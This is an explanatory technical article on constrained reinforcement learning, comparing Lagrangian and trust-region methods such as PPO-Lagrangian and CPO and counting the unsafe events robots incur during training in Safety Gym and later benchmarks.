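# Safety violations during training with Lagrangian and trust-region constrained reinforcement learning

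## What are constrained reinforcement learning methods, and what do they promise?

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to do a task well while keeping some measure of harm under a set limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) receives a score after each action and gradually shifts towards actions that score higher. Constrained methods add a second number, a cost, that records harm separately. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare among the promising uses. Most training still happens in simulators, where mistakes do no physical damage. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect that to change because some settings, especially those involving people, are hard to simulate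 well. When training happens on a physical machine, harm during training matters as much as harm afterwards.

### Learning to walk by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can, for example, teach a four-legged robot to walk. Many times a second, the robot's sensors measure its state *s* (joint angles, speed and body tilt) and its controller outputs an action *a*, a set of motor commands. The policy π is the rule that turns states into actions. In current systems it is a neural network, which usually assigns probabilities to the possible actions, so the robot moves a little differently each time it is in the same state. After every time step the robot receives a reward, here the distance it has just covered. One attempt at walking, called an episode, lasts up to 1,000 time steps and ends early if the robot falls.

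The total reward over an episode is the return. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, and maximize

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big],$$

which is the average discounted return over all the ways an episode can go when the robot follows π. With γ = 0.99, a metre gained 100 steps from now counts for a little over a third of a metre gained now.

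To improve the policy, an algorithm has to work out which of a thousand motor commands contributed to a good episode. For this it uses a critic, a second neural network that estimates the expected return from a given state. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking that action, minus the expected return from the policy's usual mix of actions in the same state. If the robot is tipping forward, throwing out a front leg probably has a positive advantage and locking the knees a negative one. Each update makes actions with positive advantage more likely.

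Algorithms also differ in which experience they learn from. On-policy algorithms learn only from steps that the current policy has taken, and they discard those steps after the update. Off-policy algorithms store old steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly, so they usually need fewer new ones.

The falls come from the learning process. At first the motor commands are close to random, and the robot falls repeatedly. Later, the same randomness that helps it find a longer stride also produces strides that make it fall. Ray and colleagues point out that standard learners without a model of the world or a replay buffer "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) write more generally in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that as long as the machine's dynamics are uncertain, the consequences of any action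 are too, so every step on the real system is in that sense an experiment.

### Charging for falls

The simplest way to discourage falling is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but then somebody has to guess the size of the penalty. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) showed in *Constrained Policy Optimization* how badly a guess can fail. They rewarded a simulated four-legged "ant" for running in a circle and penalized it for leaving a safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the ant learned to collect reward but heavily violated the safety constraint. With a coefficient of 5, it avoided violations but never learned to earn any reward. Ray and colleagues explain that no formula converts a requirement such as "at most one fall in ten attempts" into the right penalty before training. They add that even a penalty that produces a safe robot in the end does nothing to keep the robot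 safe during training.

The alternative is to state the requirement directly. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, a reward, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that the field takes from Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name, adds a cost function *c* and a limit *d*. For the walking robot, *c* is 1 on a step in which it falls and 0 on every other step. The problem becomes

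$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

where $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of an episode under π. The designer chooses *d*, the cost limit, also called the budget. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

Achiam and colleagues discount cost in their definition, just as they discount reward, whereas Ray and colleagues use the plain sum over an episode. With γ = 0.99, discounting would count a fall at step 500 as less than a hundredth of a fall, so a designer who wants *d* to mean "falls per attempt" needs the plain sum. For the walking robot, $J_c$ is then the share of attempts that end in a fall, and *d* = 0.1 allows one attempt in ten to end that way.

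Constraints can also take other forms. Wachi and colleagues compare seven, including limits on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state and limits that apply at each step. They attribute the popularity of constraints on expected total cost to convenience, since expected total cost has the same mathematical form as expected return and existing methods carry over. A cost critic estimates future cost as the ordinary critic estimates future reward, and each action has a cost advantage too. Whatever its form, a constraint covers only what the designer included in it. For example, a robot constrained only on falls can wear out its gearboxes without violating the constraint.

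### Unsafe events and limit violations

People who discuss safety in this field often use "violation" both for an unsafe event, in this case a fall, and for a limit violation, which means that a policy's expected cost is above *d*. With *d* = 0.1, a policy under which the robot falls in 5% of attempts causes unsafe events but doesn't violate the limit. A policy under which it falls in 30% of attempts violates the limit even when the robot gets through five attempts in a row without a fall, which happens about one time in six. Engineers and algorithms can't observe a limit violation directly. They can only estimate it from a count of events, and a count over a few episodes is unreliable.

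Training requires a third term because it produces a new policy each epoch, which is a round of collecting data and updating. When Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000, they ran more than 300 policies in succession, each for about 30 episodes. A transient violation occurs when one of these policies exceeds the limit while it is in use. For example, if the walking robot falls in 30% of attempts at epoch 150 and in 5% at the end, the finished policy meets the limit, but training still included a transient violation in which the robot actually fell.

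### Two families of methods

Both families build on algorithms that keep each policy update small. Data from the current policy give estimates of how good various actions are in the states it visits, but a very different policy would visit other states, where those estimates would no longer apply. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) therefore limits how much the new policy can differ from the current one, averaged over the visited states, and looks for the policy with the highest estimated advantage within that limit, called the trust region. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gets a similar effect with less computation by clipping the training objective, so that an update gains nothing from pushing an action's probability far from its old value.

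The Lagrangian family turns the limit into a price. It replaces the constrained problem with

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big[J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big],$$

a form that work as recent as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes as its starting point. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of cost above the limit. Suppose the robot earns 40 points of reward per attempt, falls in 30% of attempts, and λ is 100 with *d* = 0.1. The objective is then 40 − 100 × 0.2 = 20. For any given λ the policy's side of the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning on reward minus λ times cost. The limit *d* drops out of it, since λ*d* is the same for every policy, and has its effect only through changes in λ. PPO-Lagrangian uses PPO for the policy's side. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software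 library, an epoch begins with running the current policy and averaging its cost per episode. The algorithm then raises λ if the average is above *d* or lowers it if the average is below, never under zero. After that it updates the policy on the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage, all divided by 1 + λ to keep the scale steady. The same adjustment works with off-policy algorithms, and this ease of attachment does much to explain why the approach is so common.

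Trust-region methods apply the limit within each update. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced, uses the cost advantage to predict each candidate policy's cost. Among the candidates inside the trust region with a predicted cost of at most *d*, it picks the one with the best predicted reward. Suppose the robot now falls in 8% of attempts. CPO can consider a slightly longer stride with a predicted fall rate of 9%, but it rules out a faster gait with a predicted rate of 12%, however much ground that gait would cover. If no candidate qualifies, CPO uses the whole update to reduce cost. CPO also has a multiplier, but it computes a new one at each update instead of carrying over the last one. Because CPO limits only the predicted cost, the true cost can exceed *d*, and Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far.

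### Three promises

"Safe during training" can mean that no unsafe event ever occurs. Formally, the cost is zero at every step, with probability 1, under every policy that the robot runs. Wachi and colleagues associate such step-by-step constraints with work on planetary exploration and medical treatment, where the aim is to avoid harm even during learning. The learner needs prior knowledge to guarantee this. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the usual assumptions behind safety during training, including known or stable dynamics and a safe controller available in advance. A method can also require zero cost only after training. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the cost limit at zero, rather than the 25 often used in benchmark experiments, but claims this only for the finished policy and assumes that training takes place in simulation or another contained setting.

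A weaker promise is that every policy used in training keeps its expected cost within the limit, which Vignola and colleagues write as $J_c(\pi_n)\le d$ for every episode *n*. This rules out temporary violations of the limit but still permits unsafe events: with *d* = 0.1, the robot could fall an average of 500 times over 5,000 training attempts without breaking the promise. Proving the promise holds takes strong assumptions. Vignola and colleagues assume a prior model of the machine with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that stays within the limit for every machine consistent with the model. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) assumes a cautious policy that is already safe, and its method switches to that policy when the predicted cost of continuing would exceed the budget. Both guarantees hold with high probability, not certainty.

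The weakest promise is that the final policy's expected cost is at most *d*. It places no limit on the cost of earlier policies. If *d* allows one fall in twenty attempts, a robot that falls in each of its first 4,000 attempts and then in one out of twenty satisfies this promise.

Lagrangian methods promise only that the final policy will meet the constraint. Achiam and colleagues compare CPO with primal-dual optimization, the general class of methods that learn the multiplier alongside the policy, and note that "only the policy at convergence" is guaranteed to meet the constraint, not the intermediate ones. Convergence is a mathematical limit that a training run with neural networks need not reach. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) note that the usual automatic updates of the multiplier give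 no guarantee about the cost limit. In practice, a Lagrangian method is designed to produce a final policy under the limit and often comes close.

CPO is meant to go further and keep within the limit throughout training. In their abstract, Achiam and colleagues claim "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", but in their review of earlier work they claim guaranteed constraint satisfaction throughout training. The weaker claim is accurate for the algorithm that people run. The guarantee applies to a theoretical update that Achiam and colleagues set aside because its steps would be too small to be useful. Wachi and colleagues, in their table of methods, credit neither CPO nor the TRPO version of the Lagrangian method with a theoretical guarantee of safety, and Ray and colleagues found that CPO failed to meet the limit fully in almost all of their test environments.

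Specialists still classify CPO differently. In January 2026, Wendl and colleagues placed trust-region methods among those that aim to keep every successive policy within the limit. In May, Vignola and colleagues, a group with four of the same authors, listed CPO among algorithms that "ensure safety only at convergence". The first description fits what CPO's designers intended, and the second is closer to what users can rely on. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the field's goal as satisfying the constraints during both training and deployment, which neither Lagrangian nor trust-region methods offer. According to *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), it is typically impossible with deep neural networks to guarantee that an agent never runs a policy outside the limit while it learns. Violations that accumulate during training therefore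 need to be counted separately from the final policy's.

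## What does an average cost budget allow a physical robot to do?

A policy can meet its cost limit at every epoch and still let a robot do a great deal of damage, because the limit applies to an average over episodes. In the settings of Ray and colleagues, which many experiments follow, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each step has a cost of 1 if it includes an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, and the limit *d* on the average total cost per episode is 25. A compliant policy can therefore have unsafe interactions on an average of 2.5% of its steps, and the constraint does not fix how those steps are spread across episodes.

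### Two policies with the same average

A wheeled robot has to cross a room with a hazardous area on the floor, and each step inside the area has a cost of 1. Under a steady policy, it clips the edge of the area in every episode and spends 25 steps inside. Under an erratic policy, it avoids the area in 39 episodes out of 40, but in the fortieth it drives in and stays for all 1,000 steps. Both policies have an average cost of 25 per episode (1,000 ÷ 40 for the erratic one), so both meet a budget of 25. At 50 steps a second, the robot spends half a second in the area each episode under the steady policy and occasionally spends 20 seconds there under the erratic one. If the hazard is an open flame, the robot would probably survive half a second but not 20.

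In their experiments, Ray and colleagues also combine all kinds of harm into one constraint, although their simulator outputs a separate cost for each. Knocking over a fragile vase therefore counts the same as entering a hazardous area, and a policy can use the whole budget on whichever kind of harm brings the most reward.

For the walking robot, whose episode ends when it falls, a limit of 0.05 falls per episode permits about 100 falls in 2,000 training episodes. Chance alone would typically put the count between 80 and 120, and any transient violations of the limit would add more. Tightening the limit reduces falls only in proportion, so a limit of 0.01 still permits about 20. To have a 95% chance of completing all 2,000 episodes without a fall, the robot would need a fall rate of about one in 39,000 episodes.

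### What discounting does to a fall

Those figures assume an undiscounted sum of costs. A discount factor of 0.99 gives late falls very little weight: a fall at step 500 counts as about 0.007 of a fall at the start. A robot that falls at step 300 of every episode has a discounted cost of 0.049, which meets a limit of 0.05. An algorithm can therefore satisfy a discounted limit by delaying falls as well as by preventing them.

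Discounting also changes how much danger *d* = 25 allows. If a robot spends a constant share of its steps in danger, its discounted cost is about 100 times that share, so the limit permits danger in 25% of all steps, ten times as many as with the plain sum. A robot that stays safe for the first 138 steps and spends the remaining 862 in danger also complies. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces this distortion. At 0.999, a fall at step 500 counts 0.61 times as much as a fall at the start.

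Theorists discount future costs because the total cost of an endless episode could otherwise be infinite. Real episodes end, so a designer can often skip discounting. For example, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) develops its theory with discounted costs but uses undiscounted sums in its experiments.

### Damage on a physical machine

In a simulator, a fall only requires a reset. On hardware, some falls do more damage than others, but a cost of 0 or 1 counts a fall that scrapes the casing the same as one that breaks a gearbox. Suppose the robot falls equally often with two gaits but lands harder with the faster one. Both gaits have the same average cost and the faster one earns more reward, so the algorithm picks the gait that does more damage.

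An average cost budget also relies on good episodes to offset bad ones, which works only if the robot can keep running after a bad episode. Wachi and colleagues explain that conventional algorithms assume the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, an assumption that fails when the agent can't recover by itself from a catastrophic action. They describe a 2012 alternative by Moldovan and Abbeel, which requires that the agent can always return to a safe starting state. Ray and colleagues accept reversibility as a rule of thumb for some robots but reject it as a definition of safety, because it also rules out useful actions that can't be undone.

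Wear also changes a physical robot during training, whereas a CMDP has fixed transition probabilities and a simulator restores an undamaged robot before each episode. A physical robot may start episode 1,500 with joints loosened by earlier falls, so a policy that met the cost limit at episode 300 may now exceed it, even if the policy is unchanged. Older data in a replay buffer would also describe a robot in better condition than the one now learning from them.

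### Choosing the limit

The cost of repairs gives a designer one way to set *d*. If the laboratory can spend *B* on repairs over *N* training episodes and an average fall costs *m*, then

$$d=\frac{B}{N\,m}.$$

Suppose 98% of falls cause scrapes that cost €10 to fix, and the other 2% break a gearbox that costs €2,000. An average fall then costs about €50. A laboratory with €2,000 for 2,000 episodes can spend €1 per episode, so *d* is 0.02 and the robot may fall 40 times. The chance that at least one of those falls breaks a gearbox is 55%. A laboratory with no spare gearbox and a three-month wait for a new one should include the cost of the delay in *m*, which sharply lowers *d*.

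The calculation depends on *m*, the average repair bill per fall, which the designer must guess before training and which may rise as the robot learns to move faster. Setting the cost of each fall to its estimated repair bill, instead of a flat 1, avoids this guess. The designer then needs a sensor reading, such as impact force, that predicts the bill, and a few very large bills will dominate the estimate of the average cost.

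The limit also reduces performance. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, measured the loss in money for a simulated electricity network. A PPO controller trained only to cut operating costs ran the network for £1.58 million a day, with an overload rate of 36% on the transmission lines. PPO-Lagrangian cut the rate to 6% but raised the operating cost to £3.50 million a day. Whether the extra £1.92 million a day is worth paying depends on what an overload costs. A robot designer has to weigh slower work against more repairs in the same way.

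For some harms, such as injury to a person or the destruction of a laboratory's only, irreplaceable prototype, the only sensible limit is zero. Since costs are never negative, an average of zero means that every episode has zero cost, so the choice between an average and a stricter constraint no longer matters. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses problems in which constraints must hold with probability 1, even during training. Setting *d* = 0 in PPO-Lagrangian does not achieve this, because the multiplier starts to rise only after the harm has occurred. The multiplier can then never come down, because the measured cost can't fall below zero.

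### Stricter constraints and what they still permit

Several constraints that restrict how cost is distributed fall between an average budget and an absolute ban. The table applies them to the steady and the erratic policy, with a limit of 25 dangerous steps and a tolerance of 5% where the constraint includes one.

| Constraint | Steady: 25 steps in every episode | Erratic: 1,000 steps in one episode out of 40 |
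|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 25 | met | met |
| Any danger at all in at most 5% of episodes | broken (100%) | met (2.5%) |
| More than 25 steps in at most 5% of episodes | met (0%) | met (2.5%) |
| Worst 5% of episodes average at most 25 | met (25) | broken (500) |
| Cantelli bound on exceeding 25 | met, with no margin | broken |
| At most 25 in every single episode | met | broken |
| No danger at any step | broken | broken |

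A **chance constraint** limits the probability that something bad happens during an episode:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{for some } t\big)\le\delta.$$

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that robotics requirements often limit a probability, such as the probability of collision per episode, and that this is not equivalent to limiting expected total cost. However, the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps (Wachi and colleagues). A designer who wants at most 5% of episodes to be unsafe can therefore limit the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.05, which is very strict if an unsafe episode usually contains dozens of them.

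*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the chance constraint with a requirement on the average share of time spent in the safe region, and notes that meeting this requirement is necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, under the steady policy the robot is safe on 97.5% of its steps but never completes a safe episode. The walking robot can fall at most once per episode, so an undiscounted budget on its average number of falls per episode already limits the probability of falling. Restating that budget as a chance constraint would not prevent any falls.

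Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation with an algorithm that accepts chance constraints, then ran them on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone without further training. The result supports using such constraints to prepare a policy for hardware, but they didn't test learning on the hardware, where the falls would have been physical. They also acknowledge that their practical implementation breaks some assumptions of their theory.

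A designer can also apply the probability to the episode's total cost *C*, requiring that

$$\mathbb{P}(C>\ell)\le\varepsilon$$

for a cost limit ℓ and a tolerance ε. In finance this is a value-at-risk constraint. It puts no limit on how bad the remaining episodes are, so the erratic policy passes at a tolerance of 5% whether its bad episodes contain 26 dangerous steps or 1,000. **Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** deals with severity by limiting the average over the worst ε share of episodes. Its usual formula is

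$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon=\min_{\eta}\Big(\eta+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\big]\Big).$$

For the erratic policy, half of the worst 5% of episodes have a cost of 1,000 and the other half have a cost of zero, so the average over that group is 500. Any policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the value-at-risk limit with the same cost threshold and tail fraction. It may still have rare disasters if the other episodes in the worst group are mild enough to offset them.

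Tangri and Calliess propose a stricter condition that needs only the mean μ and the variance σ² of an episode's cost. Cantelli's inequality, a general result in probability, limits how often any quantity with a given mean and variance can land far above the mean. Their version of CPO, which they call Canary, uses it to require

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\Big)\sigma^2\le(\ell-\mu)^2,\qquad \mu\le\ell.$$

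Under the Cantelli condition, with a limit of 25 dangerous steps and a tolerance of 5%, a policy that averages 10 must keep its standard deviation below about 3.4, and one that averages exactly 25 must have a standard deviation of zero. Every policy that satisfies this condition also satisfies the CVaR limit, and therefore the value-at-risk limit, but the condition rejects many policies that are safe enough.

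Tangri and Calliess tested Canary in three simulated tasks with a tolerance of 2% and 30 training runs per method. Over the second half of training, the share of episodes above the limit averaged 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6%. Ordinary CPO, given the same goal through a cost of 1 for each episode above the limit, settled at 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1%. Canary's caution reduced its reward. In a task where a simulated ant must run far on a limited battery, it earned 81, compared with 203 for CPO and 1,321 for unconstrained PPO. These measurements exclude the first half of training, and in two of the tasks 13% of Canary's runs ended above the tolerance.

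The ant task also shows why a designer shouldn't assume that costs are normally distributed. The limit was about six standard deviations above the mean, so a normal distribution would predict that roughly one episode in a billion exceeds it, but the observed rate was some two million times higher. Cantelli's inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. However, Canary's stability advantage requires a dense cost signal, meaning that the share of episodes with any cost is larger than the share allowed to exceed the limit. Battery use provides such a signal, but a cost charged only for rare falls does not, and rare events are hard to estimate under any of these constraints.

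A **state-wise constraint** applies to each step and not to a total. It suits graded costs such as contact force, with a maximum *w* that no step may exceed. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid having one constraint per step by tracking the highest cost so far in the episode. A step adds to the total only the amount by which it exceeds that record, so the sum over the episode equals the maximum. They then require

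$$E+kV\le w,$$

where *E* and *V* are the mean and variance of that maximum across episodes and *k* sets the degree of caution. The resulting probability that an episode stays under *w* is at least

$$1-\frac{1}{k^2\psi+1},$$

where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy has. If ψ is 1, a *k* of 7 gives 98%, but if ψ is 0.01, the same *k* guarantees only about 33%. The designer seldom knows ψ in advance.

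State-wise limits don't restrict how often a robot repeats an action that stays within them. A limit of 200 newtons on contact force lets the robot hit a table with 199 newtons on all 1,000 steps. If the cost is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, the expected highest cost in an episode, *E*, is the probability of a fall. The state-wise form is then a chance constraint with an added margin for variance.

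A **remaining budget** puts the limit into the robot's own inputs. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, argue that the right action should depend on how much cost the episode has already used up, which an ordinary policy can't take into account. They add a quantity *z* to the state, which starts at *d* and changes after each step:

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma}.$$

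The robot receives its normal reward while the remaining budget *z* is at least zero, and a large fixed penalty at every step once *z* is negative. The aim is for every episode to stay within the budget with probability 1. Sootla and colleagues give aircraft landing as a case where a success probability of 0.99 may not be enough. Any standard algorithm can train on the modified problem, and a policy trained with one budget can work with others, so an operator could tighten the budget without retraining.

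This constraint rules out the erratic policy and permits the steady one, since the robot may use its full budget in each episode. With an undiscounted sum and a budget of 0.05, a single fall exceeds the budget, so the constraint effectively bans falling. Discounting weakens the ban because the division by γ makes the remaining budget grow by about 1% per step when γ is 0.99. After 299 steps without cost, the 0.05 has grown to 1, which is enough to allow a fall.

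The robot also learns from the penalty only after an episode has overspent. Sauté RL can produce a final policy that respects a strict limit, but by itself it doesn't prevent overspending while the robot learns. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) addresses this with Simmer, which adjusts the starting budget during training using either a standard feedback controller or a second learning algorithm. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reviews Simmer and reports that it improved safety during training in experiments, but mentions no guarantee.

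### When an average is the right measure

The strict constraints are harder to work with. Standard learners can handle an average cost because it adds up step by step, as reward does. A chance constraint doesn't add up this way, because whether a step breaks it may depend on everything earlier in the episode. Wachi and colleagues call solving chance-constrained problems directly "quite challenging" and find that most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. Sauté RL restores the step-by-step structure, but it needs a larger state and a penalty that the designer has to choose.

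Ray and colleagues also argue for constraints because they separate safety from the task. A reward for assembling one product contains little information about how to assemble another, but a cost for striking a person applies to both jobs. A limit also sets a level below which reducing the cost further brings no useful gain in safety, which a fixed penalty doesn't do. This is a good argument against mixing harm into the reward, but it applies equally to chance and state-wise constraints, so it doesn't favour average-cost constraints over them.

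An average cost budget suits hardware best when the harm accumulates and the owner expects to pay for it. Battery use, motor heating and gear wear add up over thousands of episodes, and the total determines when a part needs replacing. If a gearbox tolerates a known amount of work, dividing that amount by the number of planned episodes gives a sensible budget *d*. Differences between episodes largely cancel out over a long run, provided no single episode is severe enough to break something.

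A designer can set a different kind of limit for each cost. Pan and colleagues gave each kind of violation its own adaptive penalty. In the same way, a walking robot could have an average budget for gear wear, a force limit for each footfall and a much smaller allowance for falls. Contact with people would need a limit of zero, enforced by a mechanism outside the learning algorithm, such as a runtime filter that blocks the action.

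## How many unsafe events happen while these methods learn?

A designer who sets a cost limit also needs to know how much harm the robot will do before its policy keeps to that limit. In 2019 Ray and colleagues created Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, partly to measure this harm. Later benchmarks have built on its tasks.

### The Safety Gym experiment

Safety Gym has three robots. Point turns and drives on a flat surface, Car steers with two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot learns to reach a series of goals, press the correct buttons or push a box to a target. Each task has a version with some dangers and a version with many, which makes 18 combinations of robot, task and difficulty. Depending on the task, the robot receives a cost of 1 on any step in which it enters a hazardous area, presses the wrong button, or touches a fragile, fixed or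 moving object. The layout changes every episode, so the robot can't memorize a safe route.

None of these costs covers falling. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo so that even random movements should keep it upright. Their results describe collisions and trespassing, so a designer can't use them to predict how often a legged robot would fall.

Each algorithm ran three times on each task, with a different random seed each time (the seed fixes the chance events of a run). Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. If a run exactly met the limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode in every episode, Point or Car would take 250,000 unsafe steps. At an assumed 20 steps a second, Point or Car would train for 139 hours and spend about 3.5 of them in danger. Doggo would train for 58 days and spend 35 hours in danger.

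These figures count unsafe steps. If the robot typically needs ten steps to leave a hazardous area, 250,000 unsafe steps correspond to about 25,000 separate entries. The difference matters for hardware because the initial impact often causes most of the damage.

The next table gives the average scores over all 18 combinations. The first three columns of numbers come from Ray and colleagues, who divided each score by that of PPO, which ignores cost. The last column converts the cost rate into a count of unsafe steps, assuming that PPO causes 2 million in 10 million steps.

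| Algorithm | Final return | Final violation | Cost rate | Unsafe steps if PPO causes 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2,000,000 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 490,000 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 530,000 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 1,290,000 |

Final return measures how well the finished policy does the task. Final violation is the amount by which the finished policy's cost exceeds the limit, as a share of PPO's own excess:

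$$\frac{\max(0,\;J_c-d)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}}-d}.$$

If PPO ends at 125 unsafe steps per episode, it exceeds the limit of 25 by 100. CPO's score of 0.593 then corresponds to about 84 unsafe steps per episode, and PPO-Lagrangian's score of 0.026 to about 28. The formula counts any cost below the limit as zero excess, so a policy whose cost hovers around the limit scores slightly above zero on average.

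The cost rate is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps, again relative to PPO. By this measure, PPO-Lagrangian caused about a quarter as many unsafe steps as PPO, and CPO about two thirds as many.

Whether a quarter of PPO's rate is within the limit depends on how many unsafe steps PPO takes in the task. OmniSafe's benchmark page, *On-Policy Algorithms*, lists PPO's final cost on eight navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The cost ranges from 56 to 374 unsafe steps per episode and averages 184, close to the 200 assumed in the last column of the table. At that level, PPO-Lagrangian causes nearly twice as many unsafe steps as a run that complies throughout. It would be within the limit on average in tasks where PPO averages fewer than about 100 unsafe steps per episode, while CPO would need a task where PPO averages fewer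 than 39.

PPO-Lagrangian was safer but earned only 24% of PPO's return, and it earned nothing on Doggo. CPO earned 55% of PPO's return on Doggo, but its final violation was 1.065, meaning that its finished policies exceeded the limit by more than those of PPO, which has no constraint. Ray and colleagues conclude that the constrained algorithms struggle to learn to walk safely, although unconstrained PPO can learn to walk and the constrained algorithms can manage several of the Point tasks.

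### The conflict with the CPO paper

These results contradict the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, in which CPO kept to its limits and a Lagrangian method did so less well. Joshua Achiam was first author on the CPO paper and joint first author on the Safety Gym study, so rivalry between research groups can't explain the disagreement.

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failures to approximation errors in its update and infer that their tasks are harder than those in earlier tests of CPO. Their Safety Gym version also left out the learned failure predictor used in the 2017 version, a network that estimates whether an unsafe event is coming and adds cost to the steps before it. This cost shaping gives the algorithm a reason to change course before harm occurs. Hand-tuning may also have contributed, since Ray and colleagues warn that their settings may not show the best that each algorithm can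 do.

The two studies also measured different things. According to Ray and colleagues, the 2017 paper compared cost curves qualitatively and favoured methods with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. A method can do well on that comparison and still have a high total cost, for example by staying slightly over the limit for the whole run.

Later experiments suggest that the missing predictor is not the main explanation. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) tested CPO on 16 simulated tasks, also without cost shaping. Some of the tasks came from the CPO paper, including the one in which a robot runs in a circle. The final policies of CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian were each at or under the limit in 13 of the 16 tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward, and Gronauer rated it the best of four constrained methods in 10 tasks. The conditions were favourable, however, because Gronauer searched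 a grid of settings separately for each task, kept the best result and switched off random exploration for the final test.

The kind of task seems to matter more than the choice between CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. OmniSafe reports final costs for both methods after 10 million steps on 14 tasks, with a cost limit of 25. In six of the tasks, a robot has to move forward without breaking a speed limit. CPO met the cost limit in all six, and PPO-Lagrangian met it in five. The other eight are navigation tasks that resemble those in Safety Gym. CPO exceeded the cost limit in all eight, with costs between 29 and 49, and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it in five.

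CPO again did worse than PPO-Lagrangian at navigation, but by much less than in 2019. Its final cost averaged 40 over the eight navigation tasks, compared with 33 for PPO-Lagrangian and 184 for PPO. PPO-Lagrangian's results varied widely. On one button task its cost was 48 with a standard deviation of 103, so repeating the experiment could easily change how many tasks it passes.

### Ways of counting harm over a run

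Ray and colleagues recommend measuring safety during training by the cost rate, a choice they call "nonobvious and potentially controversial". They argue that a lower rate means fewer unsafe steps and that, unlike a total, a rate lets researchers compare runs of different lengths. The rate is also easy to check against the limit, because multiplying it by the episode length gives the average cost per episode, which should be at most *d*.

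A rate can leave out a lot, though. The table below compares three invented runs, each with 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25.

| Run | Final policy's cost | Total cost | Cost rate | Average excess ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 25 in every episode | 25 | 250,000 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Swinging: policies alternate between 0 and 50 | 0 or 50 | 250,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Early spike: 300 for 500 episodes, then 10 | 10 | 245,000 | 0.0245 | 0.55 |

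The run with the early spike looks safest by the final policy's cost, although its first 500 episodes were far over the limit. The oscillating run's final cost depends on when training stops. The cost rate does not distinguish the steady run from the oscillating one. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and consider the run with large oscillations clearly less desirable.

They also admit that a very long run can "average away" early harm. If the early-spike run continued for 100,000 episodes, its cost rate would fall from 0.0245 to 0.0115, even though the policy would not have become any safer after episode 500. Its total cost would rise from 245,000 to 1,145,000. Someone who pays for repairs should look at the total cost over the planned length of training and use the rate only to compare methods.

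Excess cost counts only what exceeds the limit, so it is zero for the steady run, which complies throughout, and well above zero for the other two. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark that speeds up simulation by running it on graphics processors, calculate a version of it called cumulative violation:

$$\frac{1}{d\,T}\int_0^T \max\big(J_c(\pi_t)-d,\;0\big)\,dt,$$

where *T* is the length of training and $\pi_t$ is the policy in use after *t* steps. A score of 0.5 means that the average overshoot was half the budget, as in the swinging run. Theorists who prove limits on harm during learning often work with a similar sum.

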